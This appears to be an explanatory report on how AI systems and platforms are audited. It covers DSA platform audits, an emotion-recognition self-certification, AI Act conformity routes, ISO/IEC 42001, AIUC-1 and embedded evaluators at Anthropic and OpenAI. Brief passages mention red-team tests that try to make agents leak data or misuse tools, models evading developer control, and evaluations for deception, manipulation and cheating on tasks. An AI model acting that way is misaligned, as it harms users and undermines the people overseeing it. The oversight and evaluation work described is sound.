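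The Commission has since made provisional findings on some of these duties. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes its November 2026 finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of its feed leading people into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. KPMG had reached no conclusion on those duties in 2024. On 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced similar findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In the Commission's view, this risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Both companies can still contest the findings. The first-round audits of TikTok and Facebook had reached no conclusion on how either platform handled systemic risks.

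### Payment and redactions

The audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The large accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte audited seven of the eight social media platforms in the first round, and FTI audited the eighth, X. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which an auditor is lenient with a client it depends on. They mention two neglected alternatives: rotating the firms or setting up a publicly funded audit body.

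The many negative conclusions show that paid auditors are willing to criticise their clients. Auditors could still be captured, because a firm could report late notifications but avoid questioning the recommender system on which its client's business depends. FTI found many more problems at X than other auditors found at other platforms. FTI may have been stricter, but Holznagel accepts that X may have complied less. A second firm would have to audit the same platform over the same period to show which explanation is right.

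Redactions make the public reports harder to check. The act lets companies remove sensitive information from the published version, which can be reasonable for security details or trade secrets. It is less clear why TikTok needed to redact its definition of "easily accessible". Without that definition, readers cannot check the conclusion against it.

### When the Commission supplies the benchmark

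The template has made the reports easier to navigate. KPMG (2025) found that first-round reports generally had the same structure and set out the procedures and conclusion for each article. Where the law left the criterion open, however, the conclusions are still not comparable, because two auditors can fill in the same field using different definitions and standards of evidence.

The rules on children offer a partial test of more specific guidance. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which are not binding but are more specific than the act. For example, under the guidelines a user's stated age is not sufficient proof, and platforms should verify age for high-risk content. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their own practices with these guidelines, which they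 had not done a year earlier.

Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Readers can compare both the argument and the verdict with a public text that neither Pornhub nor FTI wrote.

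## From self-assessment to certificate: an emotion-recognition system, ISO standards and AIUC-1

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire an outside auditor every year, but the EU AI Act lets the makers of many high-risk systems assess their own work. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) describes trying this with software that guesses emotions from faces. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the result is a declaration, not a certificate, because no outside body issued it.

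### Software that reads faces for an art installation

The software comes from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records the viewer's face and the film changes with the viewer's apparent emotion. Nobody maintained the original model any longer, so the researchers rebuilt it, looked for faults and improved it. The final version classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise.

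The researchers took their criteria from the AI Assessment Catalogue, a long questionnaire published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor gathers evidence on each criterion and then argues that the system meets it. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked time to cover other areas they had also rated as medium risk.

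| Measure | Stated limit | Result | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | At least 60% | 68.19% | Met |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | None | 3.56 points | Acceptable |
| Largest accuracy gap by race | None | 7.85 points | Acceptable |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | None | 45.61% | Known limitation |
| Accuracy on blurred images | None | 54.89% | Acceptable, since the installation can control blur |

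The paper sets a 60 per cent minimum for accuracy without giving a source or reason, and it sets no numerical limit for the gaps between groups. A reader can therefore check the verdict on accuracy but not the one on fairness. With a limit of five points, for example, the system would have passed on sex and failed on race.

The result for older people is the hardest to reconcile with a pass. The model correctly classified more than 68 per cent of faces of people under 70, but only 45.61 per cent of those aged 70 or over. The researchers could not find more photographs of older people, and they argue that older people are not the installation's main audience. They say the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. The 45.61 per cent could come from as few as 57 photographs, with 26 classified correctly. That would give a 95 per cent confidence interval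 of about 33 to 58 per cent, which is entirely below the 60 per cent minimum.

The confidence scores also need a second look. The rebuilt original was right about 54 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was about 27 per cent, barely more than the 25 per cent it would have had by treating all four emotions as equally likely. The researchers see this as a serious fault that the accuracy figure had hidden. It may partly reflect how they trained that model. The training method rewarded the right proportions among the model's four output numbers and ignored their overall size, but the usual formula for confidence depends on size:

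confidence = e^(largest output) / sum of e^(each output)

Outputs of (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 0) would have scored equally well in training, but the formula gives the first a confidence of 27 per cent and the second 98 per cent.

The improved model has an average confidence of 78.7 per cent, which the researchers count as a success, but its accuracy is only 68 per cent. If both figures come from the same images, the model is overconfident by about ten percentage points. A reliable model's confidence should match its accuracy, so higher confidence is not always better.

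Autischer and colleagues evaluated their own system, and they accept that an independent certifier would provide additional validation. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a legal standard, so meeting it does not establish compliance with the AI Act. A provider would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation, a way to monitor the system in use and a formal conformity assessment.

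### What an outside certifier would have to redo

The researchers published their code, which makes recomputation relatively easy. A certifier would have to do much more than that:

- **Set the limits.** The certifier would need a reason for the 60 per cent minimum and a maximum gap between groups, both fixed before anyone saw the results.
- **Check the test images.** The researchers expanded 23,630 photographs to 259,930 by adding altered copies, such as darker or blurred versions. If copies of one photograph ended up in both the training and the test data, the accuracy figure would be too high.
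- **Check the group labels.** The researchers used FairFace, another AI model, to estimate each person's race, sex and age. Its mistakes carry over into the fairness results. New York's hiring law forbids inferred labels of this kind.
- **Count the people in each group.** The report should give the number of images and a confidence interval for each group, and for combinations such as older Black women.
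- **Test the installation itself.** The researchers tested a rebuilt model on stored photographs. The certifier would need to test the model that RIOT uses, with its own camera and lighting.
- **Assess the missing areas.** Data protection, for instance, matters for a system that films visitors' faces.

Certifiers have been interested in such checks since at least 2021, when the testing company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz proposed a certification scheme for machine learning. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) list badly split data and leaks between training and test data among the common mistakes their audit catalogue should catch. They warn that such errors are easy to make and often hard to detect afterwards. The scheme covered only low-risk uses, because they thought certifying some high-risk systems was still some time away.

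### The AI Act's two routes

The European Commission's *AI Act* bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Elsewhere, such systems are generally high-risk, so the provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting one on the market. The two main routes are internal control, in which the provider does the assessment itself, and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

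The route depends mainly on what the system does:

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider chooses |
| Biometric systems otherwise | Notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | Internal control |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | The procedure in that law |

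A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission can also issue "common specifications", which create the same presumption. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the choice for biometric systems, and Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* reproduces the original 2024 text.

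Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the Act's three steps for internal control. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. No outsider takes part, although a regulator may investigate later.

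A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. Under Annex VII of the 2024 text, it can access the training and test data where it needs them, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. These powers would address several items on the list above, such as the split between training and test images.

The division produces some odd results because it depends more on the technology than on how many people could lose something important. A CV-screening tool that rejects thousands of applicants needs no outside assessment, whereas an emotion-recognition system for an art installation may need one.

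Manufacturers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI can also sometimes avoid a third-party assessment. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component, or the product itself, and the product's own law requires such an assessment. But some of those laws let manufacturers follow harmonised standards instead. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators confirmed that this option remains open when the product contains high-risk AI.

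### Dates and standards after the 2026 changes

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Autischer and colleagues gave a deadline of 2 August 2026, which no longer applies:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the main high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring and emotion recognition |
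| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the July publication of EN 18286, a standard for providers' quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert records that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month, and the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

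EN 18286 does not cover the technical requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and data quality. Companies can choose between self-assessment and a notified body for biometric systems only if standards or common specifications cover those requirements. If neither is available by December 2027, a company that launches an emotion-recognition system after that date will have to use a notified body.

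Many systems already on the market will not need an assessment straight away. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without certification as long as the design does not change significantly. The rule gives companies a reason to launch early. It also makes version records important, since a regulator must be able to tell whether the design has changed.

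There must also be enough notified bodies to do the work. Under certain conditions, the amendment allows bodies already approved under some product laws to assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in regulated products apply. The bodies will need full designation to continue after that, and they can apply for it at any time.

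### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires the organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI, assign responsibility for them, monitor its work and correct problems.

The certificate therefore covers how an organisation manages AI, not how a particular model behaves. For the employer whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.70, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would look for a procedure for assessing such risks, evidence that staff followed it and a record of what managers decided. The standard sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep its certificate after recording the 0.70 and deciding, under its own procedure, to continue using the tool.

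The certificate may also cover only part of a company, such as one product line or office. Every management-system certificate has a stated scope, and a customer should check that this scope includes the product it plans to buy.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act either. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that the standard did not fully align with the final Act. European standards bodies therefore wrote EN 18286. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organisation, but it is tied to the duties in Article 17 of the Act.

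The certificate still has some value. A company with no procedure for testing bias is unlikely to find bias, and where a procedure exists, an outside auditor can establish whether staff follow it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten governance instruments and rates ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance and on coverage of a system's lifecycle, but "none" on evidence of real-world impact and on giving buyers a signal they can use. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which advocates independent certification. It says it scored eight dimensions, but the table shows only seven.

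### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. These rules include what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Without them, a certifier could send an auditor who knows office procedures but cannot judge whether a model test makes sense.

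Under the general standard, a certification body may not offer consultancy on management systems, so it cannot design a client's procedures and then certify them. The standard also sets the audit schedule, which is normally a full audit at the start, surveillance audits at least once a year and a new full audit before the certificate expires after three years.

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines a certification body's staff, procedures and files, and watches some of its auditors at work. If the certification body meets the standards, the accreditation body accredits it for a defined field, so a certifier accredited for information security is not automatically accredited for AI.

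Because accreditation is generally voluntary, an unaccredited firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer can check the accreditation body's public register for whether the certifier is accredited for that standard. Even an accredited certificate gives no information about a model's error rate.

### AIUC-1 and repeated tests of agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, such as a customer-service agent that can look up accounts and issue refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires tests of the agent itself. Testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or misuse its tools. A company must repeat the tests every quarter to keep its certificate.

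AIUC, which sells the AIUC-1 scheme, calls it the first standard for AI agents and says it helps companies win customers' trust. AIUC also offers insurance for agents. This gives it a reason to be strict, since an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage, but it also gains business when more companies pass. AIUC itself approves the firms that audit against its standard, which is a weaker check than accreditation by a body that does not sell the scheme.

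Quarterly testing is an advantage for systems that change often. If a developer changes its model at a random time, the next quarterly test comes about six weeks later on average, compared with six months for an annual test. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggested that hosted models can change without notice, so annual test results could easily be for a model that customers no longer use.

An agent can pass a test and still fail on rare occasions. If a test consists of 1,000 attempts to make an agent reveal customer data, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent would resist all of them about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. If customers then made 100,000 similar attempts, that agent would fail about 300 times. A useful certificate would therefore include the number and type of tests as well as the result.

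In October 2026 AIUC-1 gained a link to SOC 2, a much older examination in which an independent accounting firm reports on how a service company protects customer data. Many business customers already ask for SOC 2. It spread because large customers began to demand it from suppliers, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that no law made it compulsory. Pairing the two could help AIUC-1 spread in the same way, and some evidence, such as records of who can access customer data, may serve both.

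The two documents are evidence of different things, though. A SOC 2 report may show that only authorised staff could reach a database, even though an agent with legitimate access to it reveals its contents to a stranger. A customer who receives both documents should check whether they cover the same product and period, and whether the accounting firm examined the agent's test results or only the controls around the agent.

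The schemes differ in who does the examining and whether anyone tests the system:

| Scheme | Main subject | Examiner | Does the examiner test the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | One AI system and its provider's procedures | The provider | Yes, its own system |
| AI Act, notified body | One AI system and its provider's procedures | A designated outside body | If the provider's tests are not good enough |
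| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Not normally |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An outside auditor approved by AIUC | Tests are required every quarter |
| SOC 2 | A company's controls over customer data | An accounting firm | Not normally |

### How few published audits are independent

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) found that much of the research literature on AI audits describes something closer to self-assessment. The review began with 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treated system integration as central. These audits look at how a model works with its data, users, surroundings or other AI systems.

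The researchers compared the AI audits with audits in aerospace, which use independent auditors, follow a set standard and test the whole system when that is where the risk comes from. Nearly 75 per cent of the AI audits took an internal approach. Fewer than 5 per cent, or two documents at most, cited an established standard or certification scheme. More than half did not clearly identify the auditor. The documents used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities, so even two careful audits could be hard to compare.

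These percentages describe the documents in the review, not AI audits in general. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a new method rather than applying an existing one. The searches date from November 2024, before AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 existed, and focused on academic databases. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work in industry, where most commercial certification takes place. The review is better evidence of how researchers think audits should work than of how many companies have hired an independent auditor.

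It also found that some audits claimed to cover a whole system but measured only the model. For example, one audit of software for detecting skin cancer reported figures such as sensitivity, the share of cancers the model detects. Sensitivity doesn't measure whether doctors notice the software's warnings or act on them. Using an independent auditor would not have corrected this, since an outside auditor can choose too narrow a test as easily as a developer can.

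### The case for self-assessment

The best argument for letting developers assess their own systems is that they have access to them. Davis and colleagues think this may explain why developers and managers play such a large part in the audits they reviewed, since these people have the data, the model and the authority to change it. In one radiology audit, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case the AI had got wrong, which an outsider with only a summary of the results could not do.

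Outsiders can be given more access. Davis and colleagues mention an international programme for medical devices in which regulators get full access to the systems they audit. That industry has trade secrets too, so the access problem is partly a matter of contracts and law. But even a developer may lack access to a model bought from another company. The drug company AstraZeneca encountered this problem when its AI work was audited, because it depended on outside suppliers.

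Self-assessment also allows earlier correction. When the emotion-recognition team first assessed the old RIOT software, they could not change it, so they could only list its failures. Once they controlled the code, they found that the data had no demographic labels. They then added photographs and simulated head coverings, and tested again. They also wrote the documentation as they worked, which made it more likely to match the system they built.

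Speed and cost also favor self-assessment, although the evidence is thinner. A developer can test a new version the day it is ready, without negotiating a contract or a confidentiality agreement. An outside assessment needs a qualified assessor, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Outside work can also be laborious, as rebuilding the TikTok audits was. None of the studies discussed here directly compares the cost of finding the same fault by each method, so the size of the saving is unknown.

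### The case for independence

A developer that assesses itself has a stake in the result. In the emotion-recognition study, the same people improved the model, chose which areas to examine and decided that the gaps were acceptable. They reported the poor result for older people, and there is no sign of bad faith. But they wanted to complete a successful certification cycle, and a company with a launch date would have a stronger reason to call an awkward result a "known limitation".

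Honest reporting can also put a company at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a developer that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a rival that publishes little avoids those risks. Buyers who cannot tell good systems from bad ones then trust everyone's claims less. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American term for a bad used car.

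The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital investors that fits this account. About 73 per cent agreed that companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey was small and measured opinions rather than investment decisions, but it suggests that some investors would use a trustworthy outside signal if they had one.

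Even an independent audit can be reported selectively if the client can withhold the results, as some clients of New York's hiring auditors did. A certification scheme can reduce selective reporting by listing suspended and withdrawn certificates as well as current ones. Listing every audit that started would be better still, because a company that fails with one certifier could otherwise try another without disclosing the failure.

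Papakonstantinou and colleagues reject the objection that companies lack the evidence a certifier would need. They argue that leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardise and verify them. This is too optimistic, because *Evaluation Cards* found that most published results omit settings needed to reproduce them. Some developers may hold the missing settings privately, but a certifier cannot assume that.

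They also respond to people who would rather rely on law. They argue that legislation has more force but is slow, and that voluntary certification can operate in the meantime. The delays to the AI Act support their point about speed. But a voluntary scheme mostly attracts companies that expect to pass, so it is least useful for the systems that most need checking. Certifiers can also become too close to the industry that pays them, so the paper recommends checking regularly whether different certifiers reach the same verdict.

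People argue for self-assessment mostly because it helps find and fix faults, and for independent assessment because it gives others reason to believe the result. A developer can therefore do most of the testing, as long as an outsider controls the few steps where a conflict of interest does the most damage. For the emotion-recognition system, an independent certifier could have set the limits in advance, including one for people over 70, and kept a set of photographs hidden from the researchers. The researchers could then have tested and improved the model as often as they liked before the certifier ran the final test.

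## Audits of frontier developers: the Illinois law and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The state's law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and covers companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms each company negotiated with the evaluators.

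### Whom the Illinois law covers

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

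Each company must publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The auditor checks whether the company has followed this framework and the related publication rules. The audit does not cover the separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

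The company therefore writes many of its own audit criteria, much as platforms do under the Digital Services Act, so two developers with very different limits could both pass. But the criteria are public, and a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets an auditor tell whether a company relaxed a limit after a model exceeded it.

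### The audit clause

The clause is short and leaves several important decisions to the company or the auditor:

| Item | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and payment does not depend on the result | Whether a consultancy contract or free use of models is a financial interest |
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety | Who checks this, since the law provides for no accreditation |
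| Method | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards those are |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Who decides what is necessary |
| Retention | The developer keeps the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | How long the auditor keeps its own file |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the report | When the auditor must finish |
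| Redactions | Only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Who checks that a redaction was necessary |

New York's hiring law disqualifies an auditor who helped develop or distribute the tool. Illinois has no equivalent rule, so a firm could perhaps help a developer write its framework and audit it the following year. Whether this is legal depends on how the courts or the Attorney General interpret "financial interest".

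The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- their conflicts of interest, and the firm's procedures for managing such conflicts
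- the method and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

This would fill some of the worst gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in earlier reports, in which outside evaluators gave no information about conflicts of interest and few described their access. The signature also makes an identifiable person responsible for the conclusion.

The conclusion is only about compliance, though, and a company could comply fully with a weak framework. The act does not define "substantially", so one auditor might excuse a missed test that another would treat as noncompliance.

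The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit done and failing to follow the company's own framework. For the smallest companies the audit duty covers, those with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Members of the public cannot sue under the act.

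### What the auditor can keep

The act covers only some of the seven parts of a complete audit file:

| Part of the file | Illinois requirement |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Largely covered by the act and the published framework |
| Metric record | Only a description of the method |
| Data and system version | Only the nature of the information reviewed |
| Code and settings | None |
| Evaluation log | None |
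| Working papers | No express duty to keep them |
| Report | Required, with the contents listed above |

The reference to generally accepted standards may fill part of the gap, since financial auditing standards require working papers. But the developer can restrict the auditor's note-taking, stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing documents, and require the auditor to read everything on site.

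These limits could make the usual test of working papers hard to meet. Suppose an auditor reads the results of 40 safety tests on a company laptop, cannot copy them or take detailed notes, and concludes that the developer ran every test its framework promised. An experienced colleague who opens the file later will find the conclusion without the evidence, and will have to go back to the developer, which may not have kept the same documents. A developer with real secrets could avoid this by storing the auditor's complete file on its own premises, sealed against changes, but the act does not require it.

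State officials may not see the working papers either. The act gives the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy of the report, but no express right to the papers. Any papers that either office does obtain are exempt from public-records requests. The same exemption covers unredacted reports, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, though the clause on official access also allows redactions.

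Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal law instead, if Illinois designates one. The federal law would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### California's bills and the White House accord

The Illinois law does not specify who sets the standards or who keeps track of the auditors. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed these questions. In its original form, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

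A register would help customers identify an auditor and check whether the firm is in good standing, but being listed would be weaker evidence of competence than accreditation. SB 813's legal defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The White House released a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies on 29 September 2026. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board should oversee the findings and the response.

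Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She also worries that a customer may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably help her business. Her objection is still sound, as the different arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI show.

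### Four levels of assurance

The levels of assurance proposed by Brundage and colleagues would make such differences visible. There are four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's information; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice |
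| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence and fewer company statements; a broader view of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim that it tests every model before its own staff can use it. An auditor at the first level might read the test reports the developer provides. At the second, the auditor might compare those reports with internal records and interview the engineers. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to rule out a hidden model that appears in none of the records.

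Brundage and colleagues put the best existing work at AAL-1 because most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that give more access do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Their paper came out in January 2026, before the recent arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which each now work with one or both companies, contributed to it.

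The paper also recommends that auditors choose their own metrics and criteria where necessary, rather than only checking those the company selected. An Illinois auditor who followed this advice would report whether the company had complied with its framework and, separately, whether the framework's tests were good enough. The law requires only the finding on compliance, but the auditor could address the quality of the tests to some extent in the recommendations the act calls for.

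Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. They would also let auditors change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. These aims can conflict, since nobody can automate an investigation that depends on a chance remark in an interview. An auditor can still record what prompted each change of scope and when, so that a second auditor can follow the reasoning.

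Finally, an audit conclusion should expire when its assumptions stop being true. If an auditor concludes that a model is safe with a certain monitoring system, that conclusion should lapse when the company replaces the system, even if the next annual audit is ten months away. The paper suggests combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Illinois requires only an annual audit, so the latest published report could rely on evidence that is long out of date.

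### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. The resulting arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
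| People and time | Six staff, continuing | Apollo Research: six staff for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | A separate topic for each organisation |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Intellectual property and other confidential information |
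| Delay | No power to veto publication | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Payment | METR took no payment for its first published assessment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms on publication. Anthropic can require redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

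Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Both have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

At OpenAI, each organisation has a narrower task. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect it in a model's reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

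The fourth organisation, Transluce, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will see raw reasoning from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce states that this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

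Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

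Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the White House accord. If so, a developer can satisfy the accord either by giving six people broad, continuing access or by running a set of short pilots with fixed topics, which is what Desai warned about.

### How the publication terms affect the evidence

Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if the system's logs showed the gap. Without logs, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

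The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and rumours are poor evidence, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that only its staff could reveal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

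Transluce faces a stricter limit, since it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Under the Illinois act, a developer must regularly send the state a summary of its own assessments of the risks from using its models internally, and the annual auditor will check that it has done so.

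Delaying publication can be reasonable too. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). If an evaluator finds a way to disable a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately could help attackers. But a delay could let a company release a model before customers read the criticism. A report should therefore give the dates when the developer received the findings and when they were published.

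### What an outsider can check in METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early product of this kind of access, assesses how much AI is speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company whose AI rapidly improves its successors may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

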